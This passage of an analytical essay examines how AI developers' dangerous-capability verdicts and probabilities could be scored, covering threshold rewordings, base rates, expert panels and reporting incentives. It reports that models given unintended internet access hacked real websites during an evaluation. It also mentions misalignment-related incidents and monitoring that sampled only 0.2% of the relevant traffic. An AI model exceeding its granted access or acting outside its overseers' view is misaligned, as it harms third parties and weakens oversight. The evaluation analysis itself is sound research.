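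From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally left its biological-weapons filters off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This is some evidence that few contractors tried to misuse the models, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what a determined person could have achieved, because the conversations were mostly short.

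A developer may also have evidence in its own records that it hasn't examined. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. He says Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The three break-ins are relevant to any earlier claim about what the models could do outside a practice network, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the models had not been told to attack real sites.

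### The threshold that changed in May 2026

An evaluator's record is also hard to build if the definition of the threshold changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, defines the novel-weapons threshold differently from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic introduced the new definition in version 3.3 on 26 May.

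| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| How bad the harm could be | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

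A model might halve the time an expert team needs to develop a new weapon but be unable to replace the team's leading specialist. If the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19, a verdict of "not crossed" would probably be a miss under the February wording and correct under the May wording. In a record that pools verdicts under both wordings, the same ability would count as a crossing in one month and not in another.

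Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It adds that Anthropic's earlier arguments that a model fell short of the threshold would still work under the new definition.

That may be true of the arguments, but it doesn't follow from the wording. Replacing a specialist is harder than giving significant help, so on that point a model below the old threshold should also be below the new one. But the new definition is looser about harm, so a model that could replace the specialist needed for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model below the new threshold could also be above the old one, so a "not crossed" verdict from June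 is weak evidence of whether the model gives significant help. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but still do not meet the new threshold.

Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores every other route to a weapon. He also expects any leading developer to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts some relaxations but wants a much higher bar for those made while a release is pending. If he is right about how developers behave, some of the few crossings will go unrecorded, and evaluators who write "not crossed" will look more accurate than they are.

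This was the third wording in 14 months. Under the March 2025 version, a model crossed the threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Developers can also drop a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can replicate themselves into a "checkpoint", because it no longer thought those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required stricter safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically.

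Developers should be able to improve a bad threshold definition. To keep the record of verdicts usable, they could score each verdict against the definition in force when they gave it. Whenever they change the definition, they could also assess a few models under both versions to see how many verdicts the new one reverses.

### Too few cases

Even if the wording were fixed and every outcome were settled correctly, an evaluator would wait a long time for a useful track record. If each assessed model has a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, the chance that none of 20 independent models has crossed it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the true rate is 1%, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

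So 20 models without a crossing are only weak evidence that crossings are rare. Someone who initially thought crossing rates of 1% and 5% were equally likely would afterwards give the 1% rate a probability of 70%. These 20 models also provide no evidence about the evaluator's miss rate, because none of them crossed the threshold. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator would have to catch all of 59 crossed models to show that its miss rate was below 5%. If 5% of models cross the threshold, finding 59 that did would take about 1,180 assessments.

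Real assessments aren't independent either. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic explains that it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it considered the model no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged not to have crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Opus 4.8 did do slightly better at predicting how RNA sequences would function, but skipping the other tests was a sensible way to save effort. However, if experts overlooked something in Mythos Preview, the same mistake carries over to the verdict on Opus 4.8.

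Later verdicts form similar chains. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 when assessing its overall capabilities, then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. In an extreme case, 20 models might belong to four families of five, with every model in a family on the same side of the threshold. At a base rate of 5%, the chance of no crossing is then 0.95⁴, or 81%, about the same as for 20 independent models at a base rate of 1%.

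### Retesting old models

It is hard to find out whether a model really crossed a threshold, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes for the true answer. The most direct is to test an old model again with better methods. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, don't change, so a later test can show that an earlier one underestimated the model.

Additional training can change a model's score considerably. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, as capable as possible in biology. The researchers trained it further with a web browser and data from experts in the field. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline on a set of free-response questions that the original model had mostly refused to answer, but it still fell short on debugging laboratory protocols.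 The paper attributes the higher scores partly to greater ability and partly to fewer refusals, so the original scores reflected the model's willingness to answer as well as its ability.

A retest is much better at overturning a "not crossed" verdict than at confirming one. If testers retested Juniper with better tools and it completed three whole intrusions, the original verdict would look wrong. If it failed all ten again, the credence that it had crossed the threshold would fall from 7% to about 2% at best, assuming the second test was as sensitive as the first and the two tests' errors were unrelated. If neither test included a kind of network that Juniper could break into, the second failure would add almost no evidence.

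The evaluator also has to set a cutoff date for the tools used with the model. With software from 2028, an attacker might get a 2026 model across a threshold that no attacker could have reached with it in 2026. That later crossing matters, but it doesn't make a 2026 verdict of "below the threshold" a miss unless the developer had promised to allow for future tools. Such a promise therefore needs an end date too.

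Repeating the old tests won't help if models already score near the maximum on them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about Model 2, an unreleased system, because the company's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### Expert panels that rule later

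A year or two after a verdict, a panel could review everything known by then and rule on whether the model had crossed the threshold. It would have evidence that the evaluator lacked, including retests and the experience of real users, and it could apply parts of the threshold's wording that no test captures. The panel should rule without knowing the original verdict, because otherwise it may defer to that verdict.

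The panel has to decide whether the threshold was crossed, not whether the developer's report argued well for its verdict. METR examined whether Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. That conclusion could be true even if the report's argument for it was bad, so METR's criticism doesn't make the verdict a miss.

Experts disagree about what the same evidence means, and this is the larger difficulty. Many assessments give weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory, which a model may be unable to teach. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this reliance, together with inadequate benchmarks, creates a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make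 an explosive. Given identical test results, a panel that agrees with them would conclude more often that a threshold was crossed than a panel that thinks tacit knowledge is the main barrier.

Modest errors by the panel can badly distort an evaluator's score when crossings are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have crossed and an evaluator identifies exactly those 50. The panel recognises 80% of the crossed models (40) and wrongly rules that 10% of the others have crossed (95). The evaluator then appears to have missed 95 of the panel's 135 crossings, or 70%. If the panel were wrong about only 1% of the uncrossed models, the apparent miss rate would still be about 19%. A panel can therefore test how well an evaluator predicts informed opinion, but it can't test the evaluator's accuracy unless someone first knows how often the panel is wrong.

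### Narrower questions that settle

Researchers can also replace the threshold with a smaller question that has a definite answer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a study in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned groups to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The study had 45 participants, and the groups with a model did not score significantly higher on their plans. Researchers could have scored an evaluator's forecast of that result within months.

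The score would validate the evaluator's understanding of how older models affect written plans. Planning is only one part of carrying out an attack, and the study had no group that used a language model without the internet. The study's result can't settle a claim about a 2026 model.

Forecasts about benchmark scores can be checked even sooner, but they can mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem more capable than it is. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology lab work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. So the forecast "this model will beat the experts' average" came true, but Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.8 could not replace a world-leading specialist.

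Narrow questions are most useful when they test a step in the evaluator's argument. If the case for "not crossed" depends on the claim that novices can't complete a certain procedure, a trial with novices tests that claim. Their success would be a good reason to reopen the verdict, but if they failed, the other steps in the argument would still be untested.

### Predicting another group's forecast

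Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters without waiting for any outcome. Forecasters work in two separate groups, and each person's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. For example, if the second group's median forecast was a 10% chance that Juniper had crossed the threshold, someone in the first group who said 7% would get a squared-error penalty of 0.0009, and someone who said 40% would get 0.09.

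The idea is that if the other group is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to work hard too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the method a group version of "output agreement", which rewards people for giving matching answers. It describes two studies by Karger and colleagues. The first randomly assigned people to give their opinion without such a reward, to receive an ordinary proper score based on the outcome, or to receive a reciprocal score.

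People with reciprocal scores were significantly more accurate than those who only gave their opinion. They were slightly less accurate than people with ordinary scores, but the difference was not significant. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources, which is encouraging evidence about effort. However, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to the full method. The second study showed how to run reciprocal scoring, but it could not show whether the answers were right because the question had no observable outcome.

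The weakness is that forecasters gain nothing from knowing something the other group doesn't. Suppose an evaluator has found evidence that puts the probability of crossing at 20%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen it, to say 5%. The evaluator then expects a penalty of 0.0225 for reporting 20% and none for reporting 5%. Both groups can also get excellent scores while making the same mistake, such as wrongly thinking that the need for tacit knowledge makes an attack impossible.

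So reciprocal scoring can show whether an evaluator reasons similarly to other careful people. It can't show whether the evaluator is well calibrated, and it penalizes evaluators for the unusual discoveries that an outside evaluation ought to make. Letting the groups share all their evidence before forecasting would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't fix mistaken assumptions that both groups hold.

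### How forecasts compare with outcomes

Very little of the evidence on how well people forecast AI and biological risk concerns thresholds. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, defined as one with more than 100,000 deaths or more than $1 trillion in damage. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting essay from later that year, gives the median answers.

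| Condition | Biology experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI gives novices substantial practical help, including 10% succeeding at making influenza | 2.3% | 3% |

The condition about the Virology Capabilities Test can be settled, and it may already have been met. The essay reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions chosen to match their specialities. According to the essay, this is probably enough to match a top team, though outperforming most individuals is not quite the same as matching a team.

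The risk estimates are harder to check. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 93% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 98.5% if it is 0.3%. Five such years would therefore only slightly favour the lower estimate, and nobody will be able to tell for a long time whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer.

The closest result so far for the condition about novices is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. That is below 10%, but the group had only 77 people, so the 95% interval extends to about 13%, and the tasks were not the same as making influenza. The researchers had expected far higher success rates in both groups, so here they overestimated what people could do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

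The essay also quotes odds from forecasting platforms on questions with deadlines that have now passed. A lower Brier score is better.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR report a time horizon of at least eight hours by August 2026? | 69% | Yes, by METR's usual rule | 0.10 |
| Will Anthropic announce a system at ASL-4 or higher by the end of 2025? | 7% | No | 0.005 |
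| Will Anthropic announce that one of its systems is ASL-3 by the end of 2025? | 37% | Disputable | 0.14 or 0.40 |

The essay's trend for the first question was also close. Doubling GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes from August 2025 every four months gives about 13 hours by June 2026, and METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule for treating cheating. Under METR's other ways of treating cheating, the forecast would have been much too low.

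The ASL-3 question is hard to settle. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, months before the essay quoted odds of 37%. But since October 2024 Anthropic has used "ASL" for sets of safeguards rather than models, so strictly speaking no system can "be" ASL-3. Anthropic had also adopted the safeguards without finding that the model needed them. The forecast was much too low if the release counts as a "yes", but fairly good if the question is read literally.

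The essay gave late 2026 as the median date by which AI would be able to help experts develop novel weapons. It tied this forecast to the threshold Anthropic then used, which concerned substantial help to state programmes, but Anthropic reworded the threshold in May. Anthropic said in August that its models may give significant uplift, which suggests that the forecast could turn out to be about right under the old wording. Under the new wording, which concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, it may be too early.

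In this small record, the forecasts that were clearly too high were about people's success in the laboratory, while the possible underestimates were about test results and a company's announcements. An evaluator who raised or lowered every credence to correct one kind of error could easily make the other kind worse.

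## Reporting a verdict, a probability or both

Readers have to act on capability reports long before anyone can score them. Until then, a report's form limits what readers can do with the result and how easily a developer can slant it.

### What a verdict can do

A developer can commit in advance to act on a verdict, for example by adding certain safeguards to any model that has crossed the threshold. An auditor can then check what verdict the developer gave and whether the safeguards were in place, without knowing any virology. Anthropic commits to a check of this kind about once a year, in which an outside party reviews whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

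A verdict also forces the developer to take a position. A company that published only "7%" could release the model without explaining why 7% was acceptable.

However, a developer that decides for itself what counts as crossing a threshold can keep its promise by not declaring that a model has crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that he expects developers to get round a threshold when a model seems harmless, but to act on an obviously risky model even if it technically falls short. Acting on the risky model is good for safety, but it makes the safeguards depend on the developer's judgement instead of the verdict. A verdict loses its main advantage if developers make exceptions to their thresholds. Mowshowitz would like them to honour their thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will rationalise exceptions.

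### What a probability adds

Credences let readers with different cutoffs decide for themselves, and show whether successive models are getting closer to the threshold.

But a developer that reports a probability nobody ever scores is no more accountable than one that reports a vague verdict. The developer risks nothing by writing "3%" if the claim is never resolved. Even if the model turns out to have crossed the threshold, the developer can point out that 3% events sometimes happen. The number may do more harm than a vague phrase because it looks like the result of a calculation.

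Credences can be partly checked even when no claim settles. Honest evaluators can't expect their credence in a fixed claim to rise, because if they expected new evidence to raise it, they should have raised it already. So an evaluator with a credence of 2% should assign at most a 10% chance (2 divided by 20) to that credence ever reaching 20%.

Suppose a developer gives 20 models an initial credence of 2% each, and later raises six of them to 20% or more. It should have expected at most two such increases. If the models were independent, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. Even without knowing whether any model had crossed the threshold, an outsider could conclude that the early credences were probably too low. A developer that never revises its credences would pass this check, so passing doesn't show that a report is good.

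Developers can get most of the benefits of both by publishing a credence and committing in advance to a rule for turning it into a verdict. For instance, Juniper's developer could promise to write "not ruled out" and add safeguards whenever the credence is 5% or more.

### How low is "low"?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research "low". According to Axios, it added that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests had become too easy.

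Accounts differ on whether the rating itself changed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low", but METR gives the February rating as "very low". Even if the rating did go up a step, readers couldn't tell how much the assessed risk had increased because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

It is also unclear which assessment Anthropic had become less confident in. Axios connects the sentence with Model 2, the unreleased system. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) connects it with the claim that the pace of AI progress had not yet doubled. If it concerns the threshold, "less confident" could still mean two different things, shown here with invented figures:

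| What "less confident" could mean | Credence in February | Credence in August |
|---|---|---|
| A crossing has become more likely | 3% (range 1% to 6%) | 12% (range 5% to 25%) |
| The evidence has become weaker | 3% (range 2% to 5%) | 3% (range 0.5% to 15%) |

Anthropic's sentence fits both situations, but with a cutoff of 5%, a developer in the first should add safeguards, while a developer in the second should probably look for better tests.

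According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic had already expressed less confidence in its verdict on Claude Mythos Preview than in its verdict on any earlier model. Readers can't work out how far confidence has fallen in total when neither drop is given a number. If the probability that the verdict was wrong had started at 2%, it would now be 8% if it had doubled each time, but only about 2.4% if it had risen by a tenth each time.

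Anthropic did publish some numbers relevant to how far its models are from the threshold. One internal test, CoBench, measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast, according to a report carried by Webull.

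Anthropic could have combined this evidence into probabilities. It could have written, for example, that there was a 10% chance that its models had crossed the threshold and a 35% chance that they would do so by February 2027. Readers could have compared the first figure with their own cutoffs and used the second to decide how soon to prepare. Anthropic could also have given the chance that a model would score 85% on CoBench by the same date. That forecast could be checked when the date arrived, which would give the company a forecasting record.

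Anthropic did not give a likelihood of catastrophic impact from automated research because the probabilities were hard to assess and it had no consensus on a specific figure. Disagreement is a good reason not to publish a single number, but the company could have published the spread of its experts' answers. If half of them said 1% and half said 30%, outsiders would have learned of an important disagreement that the word "low" conceals.

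### Numbers that readers can dispute

In the same report, Anthropic did give figures for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one well-resourced group would attempt such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or not.

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic cited overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the combined risk from about ten such groups. It rated this risk "low" too, so "low" here covers estimates that differ by a factor of 400.

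Mowshowitz thought several of the figures were too low, especially the chance that a large state would make an attempt if it believed it could succeed. A reader who agrees can change that step alone, which would be impossible if the estimate were only the word "low". Changing it from 10% to 50% would raise the highest estimate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10 per decade.

A low probability can still mean a large expected loss. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. At 0.2% a year, roughly the top of Anthropic's range, the expected damage would be at least tens of billions a year, although its models would not be responsible for all of it.

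A label may also include a margin for caution. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models pursuing ends their developers would reject) from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". That seems reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know about the margin may add another and count the same caution twice. If Anthropic had reported its probability estimate separately from the rating, readers could have seen how much caution it had added.

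*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that its labels are its least interesting content and that its descriptions of incidents are more useful. It notes, for instance, that Anthropic's monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the traffic in which the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating occurred. If sampling were independent, an agent that took 100 harmful steps would have an 18% chance of having at least one checked. A reader can do that calculation without trusting Anthropic's opinion about the overall risk.

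### Words with numbers attached

Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem for decades. A US estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while a State Department official read the phrase as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

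Several organisations now give each phrase a numerical range. The American scale is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is usually called ICD 203. The UK government has a similar "Probability Yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for climate reports. Their lowest terms show how much the same words can vary:

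| Scale | Lowest term | Next term | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | 20–45% |
| UK yardstick | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | About 25–35% |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Very unlikely: 0–10% | 0–33% |

A credence of 3% is "almost no chance" on the American scale but "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Juniper's 7% is "very unlikely" on both, but falls in a gap between two terms on the British scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "unlikely" is a correct label even for a 1% chance.

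All three scales are too coarse for dangerous capabilities. The lowest range in ICD 203 includes credences of both 2% and 4%. A developer with a 5% cutoff would release the model at 2%, while a government with a 3% cutoff would want safeguards at 4%. ICD 203 also has no term for probabilities below 1%. A scale for capability thresholds would need several divisions below 5%, perhaps at 0.1%, 1% and 2%, so it would be simpler to write the number.

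Defining probability terms doesn't ensure that readers will use the definitions. In experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when the scale was in front of them. Printing the range beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning but did not remove the differences. People prefer to express their own uncertainty in words, which feel more natural. A report can keep the words, but it should put the number in the same sentence rather than in a glossary.

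The British system also rates analytical confidence, meaning the soundness and stability of a judgement, separately from probability. In August, this would have let Anthropic distinguish "12%, moderate confidence" from "3%, low confidence". The rating should come with a reason, such as the tests having become too easy, because "low confidence" is otherwise another undefined phrase.

### The gain from reporting just under the line

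A reported probability won't help if the developer has a good reason to misstate it. Suppose Juniper's developer bears none of the harm Juniper might cause, and can avoid paying $5 million for safeguards by reporting a probability just under 5%. To discourage misreporting, a regulator fines the developer in proportion to its Brier score once somebody establishes whether Juniper had crossed the threshold.

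If the developer's honest credence is q and it reports 5%, its expected score gets worse by (q − 0.05)². The penalty keeps it honest only if:

stakes × (q − 0.05)² > $5 million

Here "stakes" means the payment for each full point of the score. The table also gives the stakes needed with the logarithmic score.

| Honest credence | Stakes needed, Brier score | Stakes needed, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
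| 7% | $12.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $240 million |
| 20% | $220 million | $36 million |
| 40% | $41 million | $9 million |

A proper score therefore deters large lies much better than small ones. A developer that believes 7% but reports 5% barely changes its expected score, yet it saves the whole cost of the safeguards. To prevent that, the regulator would have to charge about $11 billion under the Brier score, or $4 billion under the logarithmic score, when a developer reported 5% for a model that had crossed the threshold. No developer would agree to this voluntarily. If only one claim in ten were ever settled, the charges would have to be ten times higher.

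Making the response gradual would help more. Suppose the stakes are $1 billion under the Brier score. With a single line at 5%, a developer would gain by understating its credence by as much as seven percentage points. If the required spending on safeguards instead rose evenly from nothing at 0% to $5 million at 10%, the developer would understate by at most 2.5 points. Many more developers would understate a little, but readers could correct for a small, predictable bias more easily than for a large one that affects only some reports.

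With enough reports, auditors could also look for clustering in the credences, which they couldn't do with verdicts alone. If 30 credences fell between 4% and 5% and only two between 5% and 6%, auditors would have strong grounds for examining how the developer had reached them.

This incentive doesn't prove that any developer has slanted a report. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release, against its commercial interest, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. But readers shouldn't have to rely on a developer's willingness to report against its interests.

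### Outside evaluators and advance commitments

An outside evaluator may lose future work by writing "crossed", even though it doesn't save the $5 million by writing "not crossed". Anthropic tries to deal with this in its policy by barring external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and by barring the people who carry out a review from having close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams that rely "entirely" on AI developers for their income and standing. That is a weak test, since a group that got 80% of its income from AI companies could pass it.

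Timing also limits these reviews. Reviewers receive the report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may already have acted on its conclusion. Anthropic says it will try to work towards completing reviews before the board sees the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but Mowshowitz says it did not, and he thinks it should next time.

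It would be better if someone who bears the harm, such as a government or an insurer, chose and paid the evaluator. Anthropic itself says the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

Advance commitments limit a different bias, that of deciding what results mean after seeing them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. These assumptions include that the developers have considered every relevant threat, drawn out enough of the model's abilities, and chosen tests that a dangerous model could not fail. Barnett and Thiergart say regulators could halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

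Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, particularly for models acting on their own. Applied strictly, their rule might therefore stop development whatever the tests showed, although that may be the right policy for the most severe threats. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because outsiders could see which one a verdict depended on most.

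An evaluator can also commit in advance to how the results will change its credence. Before testing Juniper, its evaluator could have published the 20% prior and promised to report 7% if the model completed none of the ten intrusions, or 78% if it completed at least one. Anyone could then have checked the final figure against the promise. An unexpected event, such as the model cheating on a test, might justify reporting a different figure, but the evaluator would have to explain the change publicly.

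### Intermediate warning levels

One proposal from 2026 would keep the existing capability thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. These levels would be based on measurements such as how quickly people complete one step of making a weapon with a model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level.

The proposal is based on the claim that defining a threshold by an end state biases verdicts towards "not crossed", even if everyone acts in good faith. To show that a model could help someone make a novel biological weapon from start to finish, an evaluator needs evidence about almost the whole process, and testing that directly would be unethical. An evaluator can argue the opposite just by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain.

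This is right about uncertain steps but not about missing ones. A model that definitely can't do one of five required steps hasn't crossed the threshold. The bias comes from treating doubt about a step as proof of failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks the model has a 90% chance of being able to do each step, independently of the others. The credence that it can do all five is then 59%, so "not crossed" would probably be wrong. Even at 60% for each step, the credence is about 8%, which is above Juniper's cutoff. The credence would be higher if the same skill helped with several steps.

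Evaluators could correct this bias without new levels by reporting the credence, or by requiring the developer to rule out a crossing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A biased verdict also does not always leave a model unprotected. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold but still added protections against that threat. No advance commitment required those protections, however, so another developer with similar evidence could add none.

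The better argument for warning levels is that evaluators can check whether a model has reached them. A trial can establish within months whether a model halves the time a procedure takes, so evaluators would build up a track record that end-state thresholds can't provide. Warning levels would also make the response more gradual, which weakens the incentive to report a result just under a threshold. Anthropic's policy already allows that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research.

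The proposal leaves specialists to define the levels, which is the hardest part. Developers would have to replace tests that became too easy, and a model might cause the same harm without taking any of the measured steps. Reaching a warning level should therefore be an additional reason to act, and staying below all of them should never count as proof that a model is safe.

### What the law requires

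The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must prepare a report on each such model before putting it on the market, and share it with the EU's AI Office. The report must include evaluation results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company must also define measurable risk tiers and estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates can be qualitative, such as "moderate", instead of numerical.

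California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to report a numerical probability or a decision cutoff.

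The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban would be easier to enforce against a number than a label. If a company published "4%" when its own evaluators had recorded 20%, a prosecutor could compare the two figures, but if it had published "low", it could claim that "low" meant 20%. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than Juniper's developer would save by leaving out the safeguards.

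A company may also define catastrophic risk differently from the law. California's SB 53 uses the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic says its policy uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and that it addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. A "low" rating in its Risk Report therefore does not refer to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

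### A model report entry

A short report entry can include everything a reader needs to use it now and score it later. All figures in the entry below, for Juniper, are illustrative. Its threshold wording adds a success rate, a computing budget and an end date, because nobody could settle the claim without them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold wording | Given a target and no further human help, Juniper can take control of the network of a company with ordinary, competent defences in at least 10% of attempts, using up to $1,000 of computing per attempt and tools available by the end of 2026. |
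| Verdict | Not ruled out. The developer gives this verdict whenever the credence is at least 5% and the evidence does not establish a crossing. |
| Credence | 7%, with a range of 2% to 24%. The range comes from priors of 5% and 50%. |
| Main evidence | Juniper solved 20 of 40 short exercises and completed none of ten whole intrusions. |
| Main weaknesses | The practice network had no defenders who react. The credence assumes that 30% of models that had crossed would fail all ten intrusions. |
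| Decision cutoff and response | 5%. Safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent an expected loss of $100 million if Juniper has crossed. The developer will add them before release. |
| What would change the credence | One completed intrusion in the ten would have raised it to 78%. |
| What would settle the question | 29 independent attempts on the networks of consenting companies, with their usual defenders at work. No successes would count as "not crossed", and seven or more as "crossed". |
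| Who decides, and when | An outside panel that has not seen the verdict, by June 2027. |

The numbers in the settlement rule come from the same arithmetic as the earlier bounds on success rates. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would fail all 29 attempts about 4.7% of the time and succeed in seven or more about 2.2% of the time. One to six successes would leave the question open, and the panel would need more attempts.

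A government that acts at a 1% probability would want the safeguards anywhere in the range, but readers whose cutoffs lie between 2% and 24% have to decide which prior to believe.
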